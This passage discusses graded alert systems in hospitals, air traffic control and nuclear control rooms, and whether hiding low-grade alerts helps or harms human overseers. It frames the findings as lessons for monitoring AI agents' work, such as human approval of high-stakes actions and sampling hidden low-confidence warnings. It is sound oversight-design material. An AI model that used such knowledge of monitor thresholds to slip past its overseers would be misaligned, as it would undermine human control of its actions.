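Some users also grade tasks themselves, by how much is at stake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

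### Showing the low grades or hiding them

The main danger of graded alerts is that people stop reading those with the lowest grade. One clear example comes from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where software checks prescriptions for problems such as a wrong dose. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 123,914 prescriptions it flagged in 2024.

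| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The levels differed in what the software required and in the kinds of problem they covered, so the label alone can't explain the results. But doctors almost never withdrew a prescription because of a reminder. Reminders made up 42% of the flags but accounted for only 517 of the 40,877 prescriptions the hospital stopped, or about 1.3%.

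Even slight fatigue would cancel out that benefit. If seeing so many reminders made doctors one percentage point less likely to respond to a warning, about 683 more faulty prescriptions would go through, more than the reminders stopped. In Boston, hiding the mild alerts raised acceptance of the other two tiers by 2.3 and 3.6 percentage points. The hospitals are too different to compare directly, but the Shanghai reminders would be worth showing only if they had almost no effect on how doctors respond to warnings.

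The argument for keeping low-grade alerts is that people can read an alert without obeying it. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* points out that a doctor who overrides a mild interaction alert may still watch the patient more closely. Acceptance rates don't capture this, so they may understate how useful low-grade alerts are.

Some designers hide lower-level alerts from doctors. *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* describes software with eight levels of alert, of which doctors see only the top four. The hospital's reviewers moved some of the hidden alerts down from a higher level after discussing the evidence.

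Hiding the lowest grade has the same effect for the overseer as raising the whole system's alert threshold. Hiding yellow alerts on the chemical plant's four-level monitor would have halved the number of alerts with little loss, because most people were ignoring yellow anyway.

Hiding a grade can mislead people who expect to see it. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight air traffic controllers used software that predicts conflicts several minutes ahead. They found yellow alerts distracting when their main screen showed them along with red ones, and reported no nuisance alerts when it showed only red ones. But one controller saw two aircraft on course to pass about six nautical miles apart, just over the limit of five, and thought the software had missed a conflict. The software had put a yellow alert on a second screen that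 the controller wasn't using.

The controllers later said they would like yellow alerts for near misses, but their preferred cut-offs ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles. They seem to have objected to the number of yellow alerts, not to having a middle grade. The red-only version also used better prediction software, and technical faults disrupted the experiment, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of hiding yellow alerts.

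One compromise is to hide low-priority alarms but let people look them up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* tested this with six crews of professional operators in a simulated control room. Low-priority alarms either appeared on a separate screen or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them. The crews preferred to have them hidden, because the separate list contained little of use and they worried about being distracted by it or reading the wrong list in a hurry. They still wanted access to the hidden alarms to confirm what had happened after a disturbance. Their measured performance hardly differed between the two versions, perhaps because they had plenty of other information and adapted how they used it.

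Fear of blame also keeps low grades on the screen. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers and supervisors worried about being blamed if they suppressed an alert and an error followed. They proposed letting controllers snooze an early alert, which would return if the conflict lasted too long or became more urgent. The same approach could work for low-confidence warnings about an AI agent's work, if the system kept reassessing them as the agent went on. Where the evidence won't change, as with a finished answer, reviewers could check a random sample of the hidden cases to estimate how many real problems they contain.
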